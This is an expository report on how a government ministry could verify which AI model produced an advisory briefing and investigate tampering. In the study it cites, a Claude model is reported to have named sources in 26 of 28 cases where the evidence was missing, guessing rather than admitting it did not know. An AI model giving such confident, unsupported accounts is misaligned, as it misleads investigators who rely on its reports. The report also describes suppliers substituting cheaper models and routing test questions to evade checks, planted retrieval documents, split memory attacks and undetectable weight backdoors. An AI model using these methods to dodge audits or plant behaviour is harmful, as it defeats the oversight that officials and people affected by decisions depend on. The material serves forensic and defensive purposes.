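Suppliers may also switch models to save money. They can compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation), or answer with a smaller model and charge for the larger one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent on a set of medical exam questions when the researchers bought access from Google, but about 37 per cent through the resellers.

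A ministry would normally buy from the model's maker or an established cloud company, and the study covered neither. Faults occur at these providers too, though not necessarily through dishonesty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the model from choosing its most likely next words. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

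### Comparing the answers with a trusted copy

An outsider can test a supplier by sending the same prompts to it and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the two sets of answers. One common measure of the difference is:

distance = A + B − 2C

A is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, B is the same for two answers from the supplier, and C is the average similarity between an answer from the trusted copy and one from the supplier. Similarity can be as simple as the number of positions at which two texts have the same token. If A, B and C are all 10, the distance is 0. If C falls to 7, the distance is 6. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times to see how often chance alone gives a distance of 6 or more.

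Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this on Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. When a supplier used a compressed model for only a fifth of its answers, the test detected the switch about 5 per cent of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. With a smaller Llama model, the test usually missed the switch even when every answer came from the compressed version.

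Other checks on the text were no better at spotting compression. Software trained to distinguish the original model's writing from the compressed version's was right about half the time, about as often as guessing would be. On a general knowledge exam, one large Llama model scored 78.2 per cent before compression and 77.8 per cent after. Asking a model its name helps even less, because a line in the system prompt can make it give a different one.

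Tests have since improved. *KBF* (2026), which identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, caught all 155 substitutions in its trial and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses suppliers that mix in a few answers from a cheaper model. A harmless change of settings tends to shift all the answers slightly, whereas partial substitution produces a few answers that are very unlikely to come from the named model.

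These tests need no help from the supplier, and several of the newer ones are cheap to run. They work best against a careless reseller, because a determined cheat could recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

The tests also describe a service only on the days they run, so a pass in January is weak evidence of which model answered at 10.52 on 9 November. If they find that a fifth of answers came from a substitute model, they can't show whether Moreno's was one of them. They also need a trusted reference for comparison. KBF uses the maker's own service, which doesn't help when the maker is the supplier under suspicion.

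### Why the same prompt gives different text

A more direct check is to send the logged prompt to the model again and see whether it produces the same briefing. An honest supplier would often fail this check, partly because the software is designed to use random numbers to choose among likely words. If the log includes the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, a checker can repeat those choices.

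The rest comes mostly from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. A language model does an enormous number of such additions, and their order depends on the chips, the software and how many other customers' requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost tied, and the text after that word may then differ too.

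A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that makes it always choose the highest-scoring token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent one prompt to one model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services at temperature zero, no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model.

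Engineers can remove the variation by holding constant everything that causes it. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that returns the same output, bit for bit, whenever the model, chip type, prompt, seed and sampling method are the same. A checker then only has to compare two files. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) would reduce the computation needed for checking by re-running only randomly chosen segments. The checker gives the model the prompt and the answer up to some point, and sees whether it continues in the same way. Both methods require matching hardware and software, which is difficult for a supplier that runs one model on several kinds of chip.

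### Allowing for honest differences

Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences and measure whether they are too large to be innocent. Their method, Token-DiFR, uses the way many systems pick the next token. The software adds a random amount, fixed by the seed, to each candidate's score:

total = score + temperature × random amount

It then picks the highest total. The checker repeats the sum on a trusted copy of the model with the same seed, and measures how far the total for the supplier's token falls below the highest total.

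In the earlier example, "suspend" scores 2 and "maintain" scores 1. At the licence log's temperature of 0.7, random amounts of 0.1 and 1.4 would bring their totals to 2.07 and 1.98. If the supplier reported "maintain", the shortfall would be only 0.09, which rounding might explain. If the random amount for "maintain" were −0.5 instead, its total would be 0.65 and the shortfall 1.42, which is much harder to explain. The checker averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the average with averages from honest runs on different machines.

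In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to tell a heavily compressed model from the original almost every time. A 500-word briefing is roughly 670 tokens, so one briefing might be enough to detect heavy compression. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, so a checker would have to pool several briefings, and the result would apply to the batch, not to any one briefing. With one model on mixed hardware, the standard version of the method couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

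The supplier does no extra computing, and the checker can process a finished text several times faster than the model wrote it. But the licence file's single entry for temperature is not enough. The log must also include the seed, the other sampling settings and enough detail about the supplier's software to repeat the draw. Without a shared seed, the checker can test only answers given at temperature zero, and a dishonest supplier could use the real model only for those.

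The checker also needs the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues say outsiders can't use their method on a closed model, one whose weights the supplier keeps secret.

### When the model has gone

Suppose the exporter's lawyer wants to re-run the licence briefing in 2028. By then the supplier may have withdrawn the model "brief-2026-09-14". If the supplier redirects requests for that model to a newer one, the re-run could produce different advice, and an investigator who doesn't know about the switch might suspect that somebody had tampered with the log.

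A provider can replace a model at short notice. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek announced that from 14 September it would answer all requests for V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash. A ministry would have had four days to replay any V4 Pro briefings it expected to defend in court. DeepSeek later kept V4 Pro available because customers wanted it.

If the model is open, the ministry can keep its own copy of the weights, with a hash to identify them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, takes up about 15 gigabytes, and a model with a trillion weights would need about a terabyte at one byte per weight. The ministry should also keep the software that ran the model. An exact replay may require the same type of chip, which could be harder to find after ten years than the files.

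With a closed model, the ministry depends on its contract, which could require the supplier to keep retired versions available to investigators for as long as a decision can be challenged, or to leave a copy with a trusted third party. If neither is possible, the ministry could rerun its most important briefings before the model is retired and log the results. Even if the model is lost, the log still holds the advice Moreno received.

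### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof would let a supplier show that a particular set of weights produced an answer without revealing the weights. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights but keeps them hidden. With each answer, it provides a proof that the calculation used those weights. The ministry can check the proof without trusting the supplier's staff or computers, but it still needs a reason to believe that the committed weights belong to the model named in the contract.

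The method is far too slow for briefings. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system took about 2,646 seconds per token to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A proof for a 670-token briefing would take more than 20 days. Another system took 803 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights, or more than 18 days for 2,000 tokens. These figures are from 2024 and 2025. Later systems may be faster, but they would need to be about 60 times faster to produce a proof for the 670-token briefing within an eight-hour working day.

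### Proof by hardware

Attestation is much faster, but it requires trust in the chip makers. Some processors can run software in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or change from outside. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, used this feature to record how a model produced an answer. Their system works in four steps:

1. The processor hashes the software as it loads it into the protected area.
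2. That software hashes the model's weights, the prompt, the earlier conversation and the reply.
3. The hardware signs these hashes with a key that ordinary software can't reach, and adds evidence that the graphics chip is genuine and correctly set up.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with trusted reference values.

If the hashes match, the customer knows that this software ran this model on this prompt and returned this reply. The evidence is about one answer, unlike the tests on text, and it doesn't require anyone outside the company to hold the weights, unlike a re-run.

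The researchers ran their system on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. With Llama 3.1 8B, attesting one prompt raised the total time from about 15 seconds to 43. Nearly all the extra time went on hashing, mostly of the model itself, so it made up a smaller share of longer sessions. For a session of 50 prompts, the total time rose by 4 to 13 per cent, depending on the model. These figures leave out the slowdown from the protected area itself, which Cai and colleagues measured separately. They found that a busy server handled about 3 per cent less text.

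The protection assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as promised. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the machine and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. This gap matters when the supplier is the suspect and has the machine in its own building, although tampering with chips takes far more effort than changing a name in a settings file.

Reference values are the other weak point. If a supplier publishes no hash for "brief-2026-09-14", the ministry can prove that the same weights answered in November and January, but not that they were the weights it paid for. The ministry also needs to know what the measured software does. A program that secretly rewrites prompts can still have a valid hash, so someone independent has to read the code.

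### Proving what the model read

Links are poor evidence of what a model read because the linked pages can change. The newspaper in the licence case might correct its article in December or replace the photograph. The ministry's software should therefore save each passage exactly as sent to the model, along with the whole document, so that a reader can check whether the passage left out a qualification in the next paragraph. The software should also record hashes of both in the shared log.

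This proves that the ministry held the text at the time, but not that the newspaper published it, because an official could have saved a doctored copy. If the source is likely to be disputed, the ministry should also ask an independent web archive to capture the page the same day.

The ministry can save passages only if it receives them. It has the text when its own software searches its own documents, but it may get only an answer and a few links when the supplier's system searches the web. In that case, the contract should require the supplier to return the text of every result it gave the model, including results the answer doesn't cite.

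A passage can also leave the ministry and never reach the model, for example because the supplier's software shortened a long prompt to make it fit. Attestation can cover most of the path from the ministry to the model. The ministry hashes the prompt it sent, including the passages, and compares the result with the signed hash. If they match, passages A to D reached the protected software intact, and the code shows what happened to them next.

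None of this proves that a passage influenced the answer. A citation doesn't prove it either, because the model may have quoted the newspaper article to support a conclusion it would have reached anyway. Investigators can run the prompt many times with the passage and many times without it, since the answer varies by chance. This can show how the passage tends to affect the advice, but not whether it determined the particular answer Moreno received.

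### What a government can get from a closed supplier

A ministry that uses a closed model can't re-run its answers independently, but it can ask for better evidence before it signs the contract. The simplest request is for a dated identifier for each version, a statement of any compression, and notice of changes. Cai and colleagues urge suppliers to disclose exact versions, including compression. The ministry's log should store both the model name it requested and the model name returned, along with any notice of rerouting. Under Anthropic's revised policy, for instance, software that calls Fable 5 receives a reason when a safeguard blocks a flagged request, which a log can record automatically.

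The ministry could also ask the supplier to sign each answer together with the model's identifier. The supplier couldn't later deny having given that identifier, and a false one would be a documented breach of contract. The signature wouldn't prove that the identifier was correct.

To detect unannounced changes, the ministry can send a fixed set of questions every week and compare the answers with earlier ones. It should keep the questions secret and mix them with ordinary requests so that the supplier can't easily identify them. The comparison is more sensitive if the supplier also returns the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word). In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic returned none. This method can show that the service has changed, but not which model it uses, because the ministry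 has no trusted copy of a closed model for comparison.

Stronger checks need the supplier's cooperation. Karvonen and colleagues note that suppliers can use Token-DiFR on their own traffic, so a contract could let an independent auditor supervise such a check on a sample of the ministry's briefings. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both support graphics chips suitable for attestation, but the supplier must agree to provide it. Cai and colleagues regard adoption by suppliers as the main obstacle.

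The stronger checks aren't worth the trouble for every file. In the dispute over licence 7731, the log already holds the model's answer and Moreno's edit, and the exporter's case would be much the same whichever weights produced the text. The model's identity matters more if the ministry suspects interference or needs to find every briefing that a faulty version produced. For decisions where those risks are serious, the ministry could run an open model on its own machines, where it can keep the weights and repeat the run, even if a closed model would produce a better briefing.

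## Could investigators find a tampered advisory pipeline from its records?

Suppose a rival of the exporter wants licence 7731 suspended and tampers with the ministry's AI assistant. With good records, investigators have a fair chance of showing that somebody altered the pipeline. Tracing the change to the rival is harder, because the logs only show which account was used, and an intruder may have used someone else's. Proving that the tampering changed the decision is harder still, since Lindqvist might have suspended the licence anyway.

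Many organisations couldn't start such an investigation. Tziakouris and Biasiotto (2025) write in *A Forensic Logging Framework for LLMs* that existing systems built on language models don't give investigators reliable records for reconstructing an incident.

### Where someone can alter the advice

| Point of tampering | What would show it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full text sent to the model, compared with the version the ministry approved | A version number alone, or a log that misses instructions the supplier adds later |
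| Weights | A hash of the weights, if somebody swapped them after the supplier published the hash | Any field, if the supplier's training had already put the behaviour there |
| Searched documents | The saved passage, compared with the publisher's own copy | A link, or the hash of a passage that was false from the start |
| Stored memory | A copy from the time of the question, with the date and origin of each item | The memory as it stands today |
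| Tool results | The request and reply, compared with the tool owner's records | The reply alone, if the tool's database is false |
| Human editing | The raw output beside the final text, with the editor's name | The final text, or the editor's stated reason |

Most of these checks rely on a second copy that the attacker couldn't change.

Deletions are harder to spot than insertions. Someone who wanted to protect the exporter could remove the embassy note about the two missing cameras from the ministry's files before Moreno asked her question. The log would then list three passages instead of four, and nothing would look wrong. The ministry could save a list of all its searchable documents every night so that investigators could see what had disappeared.

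### The change to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI traced the replies to a change in the system prompt. In a statement that Gizmodo quotes, the company said somebody had made an unauthorised modification at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

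xAI published this explanation the day after the change. Since it could give the time so precisely, it probably had a usable record of edits to the prompt. But the alarm came from users, who noticed because Grok kept raising the subject in unrelated conversations. An instruction to be slightly more suspicious of one exporter would have been much harder to notice.

xAI didn't name anyone responsible in its statement, and Engadget noted that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of the relevant public replies within hours.

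xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025), and it later published Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can now compare one published version with the next, but they have to take xAI's word that Grok is running the published text.

### Tracing a bad answer to a planted document

Researchers have made more progress with planted documents. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that starts with a question and an answer that a user has reported as wrong. It retrieves the five most relevant documents and asks a language model whether each one would lead to that answer. It sets aside any that would and searches again until it has five that wouldn't.

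RAGForensics was tested on collections of millions of texts, with five false texts planted per question. The test used 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on each of three collections. RAGForensics correctly classified between 97 and almost 100 per cent of the documents it examined.

RAGForensics has a weakness: a language model has to read the planted text, which may contain instructions meant to mislead the model. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, reports that RAGForensics missed up to 87 per cent of the planted texts in attacks of this kind. Their newer system, RAGOrigin, measures how closely each document matches the question and how probable the wrong answer becomes when a model reads that document alone, instead of asking a model to judge the document. In tests with 100 wrong answers per attack on each collection, it classified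 97 to 100 per cent of the documents correctly and wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of the legitimate ones. Each case took about two seconds on a large server.

The researchers got these impressive results on questions with factual answers, such as who runs OpenAI, and they already knew which answers were wrong. A recommendation to suspend a licence is neither true nor false, so people may never think to report a tampered one. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes tracing as something done after a bad output is discovered. A newer method, in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), doesn't require the wrong answer in advance, so a ministry might be able to use it to screen documents before anyone complains.

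RAGForensics can also help distinguish attacks from ordinary mistakes. Investigators remove the documents it flags and ask the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the tool's designers conclude that no attack caused it. That conclusion is reasonable only if RAGForensics found every planted text and nobody has tampered with the model's weights.

Both systems search the document collection as it stands during the investigation, so an attacker could avoid detection by deleting the planted text after the briefing went out. Cui and Liu (2026) avoid this problem in *Needle-in-RAG* by saving the exact passages the model received. When an answer looks wrong, their software blanks out one passage at a time and asks the model again. It then does the same with sentences and phrases inside the passage that affected the answer most.

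The tests covered six models and five attacks. Each score measured how well the text the method picked out overlapped with the planted text, where 1 is a perfect match. Average scores for the five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one collection and from 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder one. The method works best when the planted text explicitly states the wrong answer. It also needs the full text of each passage, so records that contain only hashes are not enough.

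### What ordinary logs leave out

Many AI systems keep much coarser logs. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an inquiry into GPT-Researcher, a program that had written a false report about a company's shares. Its log listed the research plan, the web pages it had visited and its calls to the language model. These records were enough for the analyst to rule out a model error and doctored web pages, which left the program's own document store as the remaining possible source.

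The log didn't record which files the program had opened, and such a store can hold hundreds of them. The source code still had 1,518 places where the false text might have come in. The researchers' tool narrowed these to the correct one, and did the same in seven other incidents. But finding the right line of code identifies the poisoned file only if the program logged the file's name. If it didn't, the developers learn what to log in future.

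A log can also contain every record but lack the links between them. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, studied AI agents making payments in a simulated bank. An agent might give "in-3" as the basis for a payment, but an investigator can't tell which document that is without a table matching labels to documents. The researchers removed the table and asked a Claude Sonnet model to identify the sources. The model still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases where the answer depended on the missing table.

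Twenty-two of those guesses were right, which makes guessing more dangerous, because a reader of the report can't tell which ones are wrong. With the table restored, the model gave a properly supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple matching program made no mistakes with or without the table, since it gave no answer when the evidence was missing. Investigators should therefore use ordinary software for this kind of matching, even if they use a language model to read the rest of the log.

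Stored memory presents a similar problem. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes each memory that the agent retrieved, replays the task and checks whether the harmful behaviour weakens. It also looks for memories that contradict similar ones. On a set of questions, deleting the suspect memories cut the attack's success rate from 70 per cent to zero with GPT-4o, and from 70 to 10 per cent with a DeepSeek model. Deleting the same number of memories at random made almost no difference. The paper notes that systems don't always log which memories they retrieved. Investigators can repeat the search, but they may get different memories if the store has changed since.

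### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Suppose an employee of the supplier trains the model "brief-2026-09-14" to recommend suspension whenever a prompt contains a rare phrase. Engineers call this a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. The supplier doesn't know about the backdoor and publishes a hash of the finished weights.

In November every check passes. The hash matches, the hardware's attestation is valid, nobody has touched the log, and a replay produces the same advice. The ministry did use the model the supplier released. But an integrity check can only show that something hasn't changed since its fingerprint was recorded, and in this case the tampering happened before then.

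More testing may not reveal a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, given standard assumptions in cryptography. They imagine a bank that buys its loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier can get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount, and could sell this service to applicants.

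They show two ways to do this. In the first, the supplier adds a component that checks the model's input for a hidden digital signature. A tester who can only put questions to the model cannot feasibly find even one input where it behaves differently from a clean model, because that would require forging a signature. The second works even against a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The supplier trains the model normally but starts from specially chosen numbers that look random. The proof for this second method covers certain simple kinds of network, not today's large language models.

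Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, cites a 2024 method for writing such a backdoor directly into the weights, and a 2025 proof that some backdoors cannot be defended against if the attacker can freely choose the model's function. Kaneko's own result is more encouraging, and concerns backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on false training examples. If the model can learn the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it too by repeating the training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

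The defender needs the model's weights, which a closed supplier is unlikely to share, and many inputs that trigger the backdoor. A single suspicious briefing supplies only one such input. Kaneko expects triggering inputs to come from deliberate testing or analysis after an incident, and ordinary logs to supply harmless ones for comparison. The ministry should log prompts character for character, because software that corrects spelling or spacing before saving them could erase the trigger.

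Without the weights, the ministry can still reword the logged prompt and see whether the advice changes, or give the prompt to a model from an unrelated supplier. Neither test is conclusive, since advice also varies between untampered models and with the wording of the prompt. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a related defence, in which the user adds random noise to every input. They warn that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to survive it.

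### How many briefings would reveal a shift?

If investigators can't find the altered part, they can look for its effect on the advice. Suppose the assistant used to recommend suspension in 50 per cent of licence briefings, and they want to know whether the rate has risen to 60 per cent. The number of briefings they need from each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

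Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 briefings each before and after the change.

A licensing office with 500 similar cases a year would collect that many in about nine months. A minister who takes 20 major decisions a year would need more than 19 years both before and after the change. Detecting even a jump from 50 to 80 per cent takes about 36 briefings before the change and 36 after. A minister's decisions on sanctions, budgets and hospitals are also hardly comparable.

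A careful attacker would also target only a few cases. If the tampering moves the overall rate from 50 to 51 per cent, investigators need about 39,000 briefings from each period to detect it. A large shift may also have an innocent cause, such as a war that makes exported cameras more likely to end up with soldiers.

The ministry can control for changes in the outside world by running the same old cases through both the current assistant and the version from before the suspected change. Because the cases are identical, any difference beyond chance comes from the assistant. The test takes hours instead of years, but it won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the old prompts happens to contain the trigger.

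### Replaying a single briefing

For one large decision, investigators can test a suspect source by replaying the conversation with and without it. Suppose they think the exporter's rival gave the newspaper the old photograph. They load the logged model version, prompts, settings and passages, and run the conversation 100 times with the newspaper article and 100 times without it. They should start from Moreno's first question, because the article may have influenced the model's first answer, which the model read before writing its recommendation.

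The results below are invented.

| | Recommends suspension | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| With the article | 82 | 18 |
| Without the article | 31 | 69 |

The difference is 51 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.31 × 0.69/100), or about 12 points. The true effect probably lies between 39 and 63 points, so the article clearly influenced the advice.

Investigators can also estimate whether the article caused the answer Moreno received. If the two rates are exact, the model would have made at most 31 of every 82 recommendations to suspend without the article. The article therefore caused at least 51 of the 82, or 62 per cent. It is more likely than not that the model wouldn't have recommended suspension to Moreno without the article, but a lot of doubt remains.

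The result depends on what takes the article's place. Cui and Liu leave the other passages unchanged, which isolates the effect of the suspect text. If investigators repeat the search instead, the next document on the list moves up and may contain the same claim. The new results come closer to what Moreno would have read if nobody had planted anything, provided the rest of the collection hasn't changed.

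Removing one source at a time can also miss an attack. If two articles carried the photograph, the output might change only when both are removed. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites an attack that splits a harmful message among several stored memories, each of which looks harmless. Investigators would then have to test removing sources in combination. Four passages give 15 combinations, but 20 give more than a million, so investigators would have to pick the most likely ones. They can't run any of these tests if the supplier has withdrawn the model and nobody kept a copy.

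### Who did it, and did it change the decision?

Even a convincing replay doesn't identify the attacker. If somebody added a false document to the ministry's own files, the upload record shows the account name, and investigators can ask who was using that account. They have no such lead for the newspaper article, because the ministry's search found it in the ordinary way, and the newspaper may have printed the photograph in good faith. Any proof of the rival's involvement would be in messages between the rival and the newspaper, which the ministry's logs don't contain.

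The replay also stops at the model's output, which Lindqvist never saw in full because Moreno had cut the warning about the photograph. Even if the rival planted the photograph, Moreno's honest edit made it more persuasive. The record shows the edit, but investigators can't repeat Lindqvist's decision 100 times with the warning and 100 times without it to see whether the edit changed the outcome.

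For the last step, investigators have to rely on her rationale. In it she names the photograph and the two missing cameras as what persuaded her, which is good evidence that the photograph mattered. She doesn't say whether the missing cameras alone would have been enough. Investigators can ask her, but by then she will know that the photograph was misleading, which may affect her answer.

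## Does having to write down reasons reduce automation bias?

Having to write down reasons probably helps a little if the official knows, before she reads the advice, that someone will read her explanation carefully. Filling in a box at the end of a form after she has made up her mind may do nothing, or may make her more confident in a bad decision. The evidence is indirect. Psychologists have tested how people behave when they expect to be held accountable for a decision, and when they have to think before seeing a machine's advice, but none of the experiments below asked officials to write a rationale like Lindqvist's. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

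### Students and pilots

The early experiments used flight simulators. Skitka asked 80 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. The students knew that these instruments were always right, but they followed the monitor an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter followed it every time.

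They did this even though they underestimated the monitor's accuracy, guessing about 82 per cent when it was actually 94 per cent. A general warning that the machine makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Accountability looked more promising. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported on two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were less prone to automation bias. In a follow-up experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), making students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced their errors, but not every kind of accountability did.

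But when the same researchers tested professional pilots in a simulated modern cockpit, making some of them accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the feeling may not have caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots are also already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's demand may have added little. The same could be true of a minister, since having to fill in a form doesn't ensure that she feels accountable.

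Another experiment with students had a clearer result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an automated aid. Those whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time. The difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable, apparently because they compensated for the less reliable aid.

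### When accountability makes people think

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999 and found that most kinds don't improve judgement. In an interview, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock calls the useful kind "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must explain themselves to a reader whose views they don't know. The reader should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and judge the decision process rather than the outcome.

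Each condition removes a way to avoid careful thought. People who know what the reader thinks can simply agree with him. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes a 1983 study in which people who had to answer to someone with known liberal or conservative views shifted their stated opinions towards that person's. People who have already committed themselves tend to spend their effort on proving that they were right, which Tetlock calls post-decisional bolstering. His example is Lyndon Johnson's conduct of the Vietnam War. In Tetlock's study of a murder trial, accountability made people process the evidence better only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence.

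Suppose a ministry's form reads "I have reviewed the AI-assisted briefing and approve the recommendation. Reasons:", followed by three blank lines and a space for a signature. This form meets these conditions rather poorly.

| Condition | The sign-off form |
|---|---|
| She knows in advance that she must explain | Partly met. She knows that the form exists, but she opens it after reading the recommendation |
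| She doesn't know the reader's views | Usually not met. The reader is her own superior |
| The reader is informed and wants accuracy | Doubtful. An auditor may check only that the lines aren't blank |
| The reader judges how she decided | Often not met. People read the file after something has gone wrong |
| She accepts the reader's right to ask | Met for a superior or a court, less surely for a hostile newspaper |

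Lindqvist's rationale is better because she wrote it before she decided and after Osei had objected, and she included what would change her mind. But she had already read a page that recommended suspending the licence, so she may have made up her mind before she wrote it.

The ministry could meet more of the conditions with little extra work. Lindqvist could write two or three lines on the case before she reads the briefing. The ministry could also pick a reviewer at random from a panel after she has written her reasons, so that she can't tailor them to one person.

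Reviewers who share a department's outlook would weaken the effect. *Do the Right Thing* finds that accountable managers may stress whatever information is acceptable to the people they answer to, rather than the most accurate. In an advertising agency, the research department is likely to favour numbers and the creative department to favour personal judgement. A licensing office that prides itself on caution might similarly get cautious reasons, whatever the facts of the case.

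### Judging the method or the result

When people are judged by their method rather than their results, the rules can turn into ritual, and people may then put their effort into looking rigorous. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss this weakness in relation to US intelligence analysts. They classify the 2007 version of Directive 203, which has rules on sources, assumptions and alternatives, as a way of judging method. But judging analysts by results can be unfair when events are unpredictable, and it tempts people to improve their scores instead of their work. At the food company Heinz, for example, managers whose bonuses depended on rising profits changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth.

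Tetlock and Mellers suggest experimenting with a mixture of judging people's reasoning and judging their results, which a decision record would make fairly easy. If Lindqvist adds to her reasons the probability that inspectors will find all 40 cameras, a reviewer can judge her reasoning now. After 50 cases, the ministry can compare her forecasts with what happened. One wrong forecast would be weak evidence of poor judgment, since she may have been unlucky.

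### Expecting to justify a decision

Two experiments come closer to testing the rationale field, though neither does so directly. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources with an AI agent, and half of them expected to justify their strategy. Accountability led people to share more. Sharing more with an AI agent is a change in behaviour, but it isn't the same as checking the agent's advice.

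In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) studied people choosing job applicants from a dashboard with AI recommendations. Some received only general information, some also learned that the system could make errors, and some were reminded that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led to more checking, but the reminder about responsibility didn't. People who checked more tended to pick more suitable applicants.

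Many sign-off forms do little more than remind signers that they are responsible. The result suggests the ministry should use the space above the signature for something more specific, such as mistakes reviewers have recently found in the assistant's work. A note like "In March it confused two companies with similar names" would give Lindqvist something to check. The students in Skitka's simulator knew their monitor could be wrong but didn't know where to expect errors, and they still followed it.

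Having to justify a decision can increase reliance on an algorithm. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out that people can make worse decisions when they anticipate what a third party wants. Managers who report to outsiders may expect those outsiders to value an algorithm's advice. An official in that position could find "I followed the model" the easiest reason to defend, particularly if her superiors chose the model.

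### Thinking before seeing the advice

An organisation can make people stop and think at the moment of decision, instead of asking them to explain themselves to somebody. Psychologists call methods that do this cognitive forcing functions. Doctors use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and instructions to explicitly rule out an alternative. A rationale field with the question "What else could explain the photograph?" would be another example.

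Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of presenting AI advice with 199 online workers in the United States. Each worker looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, set to recognise the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, suggested replacements. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer after seeing them.

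When the AI was wrong, workers who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient to remove only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent in the forcing designs. Workers without AI managed 49 per cent on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. It also reduced the share who followed the AI's mistake from 64 to 48 per cent.

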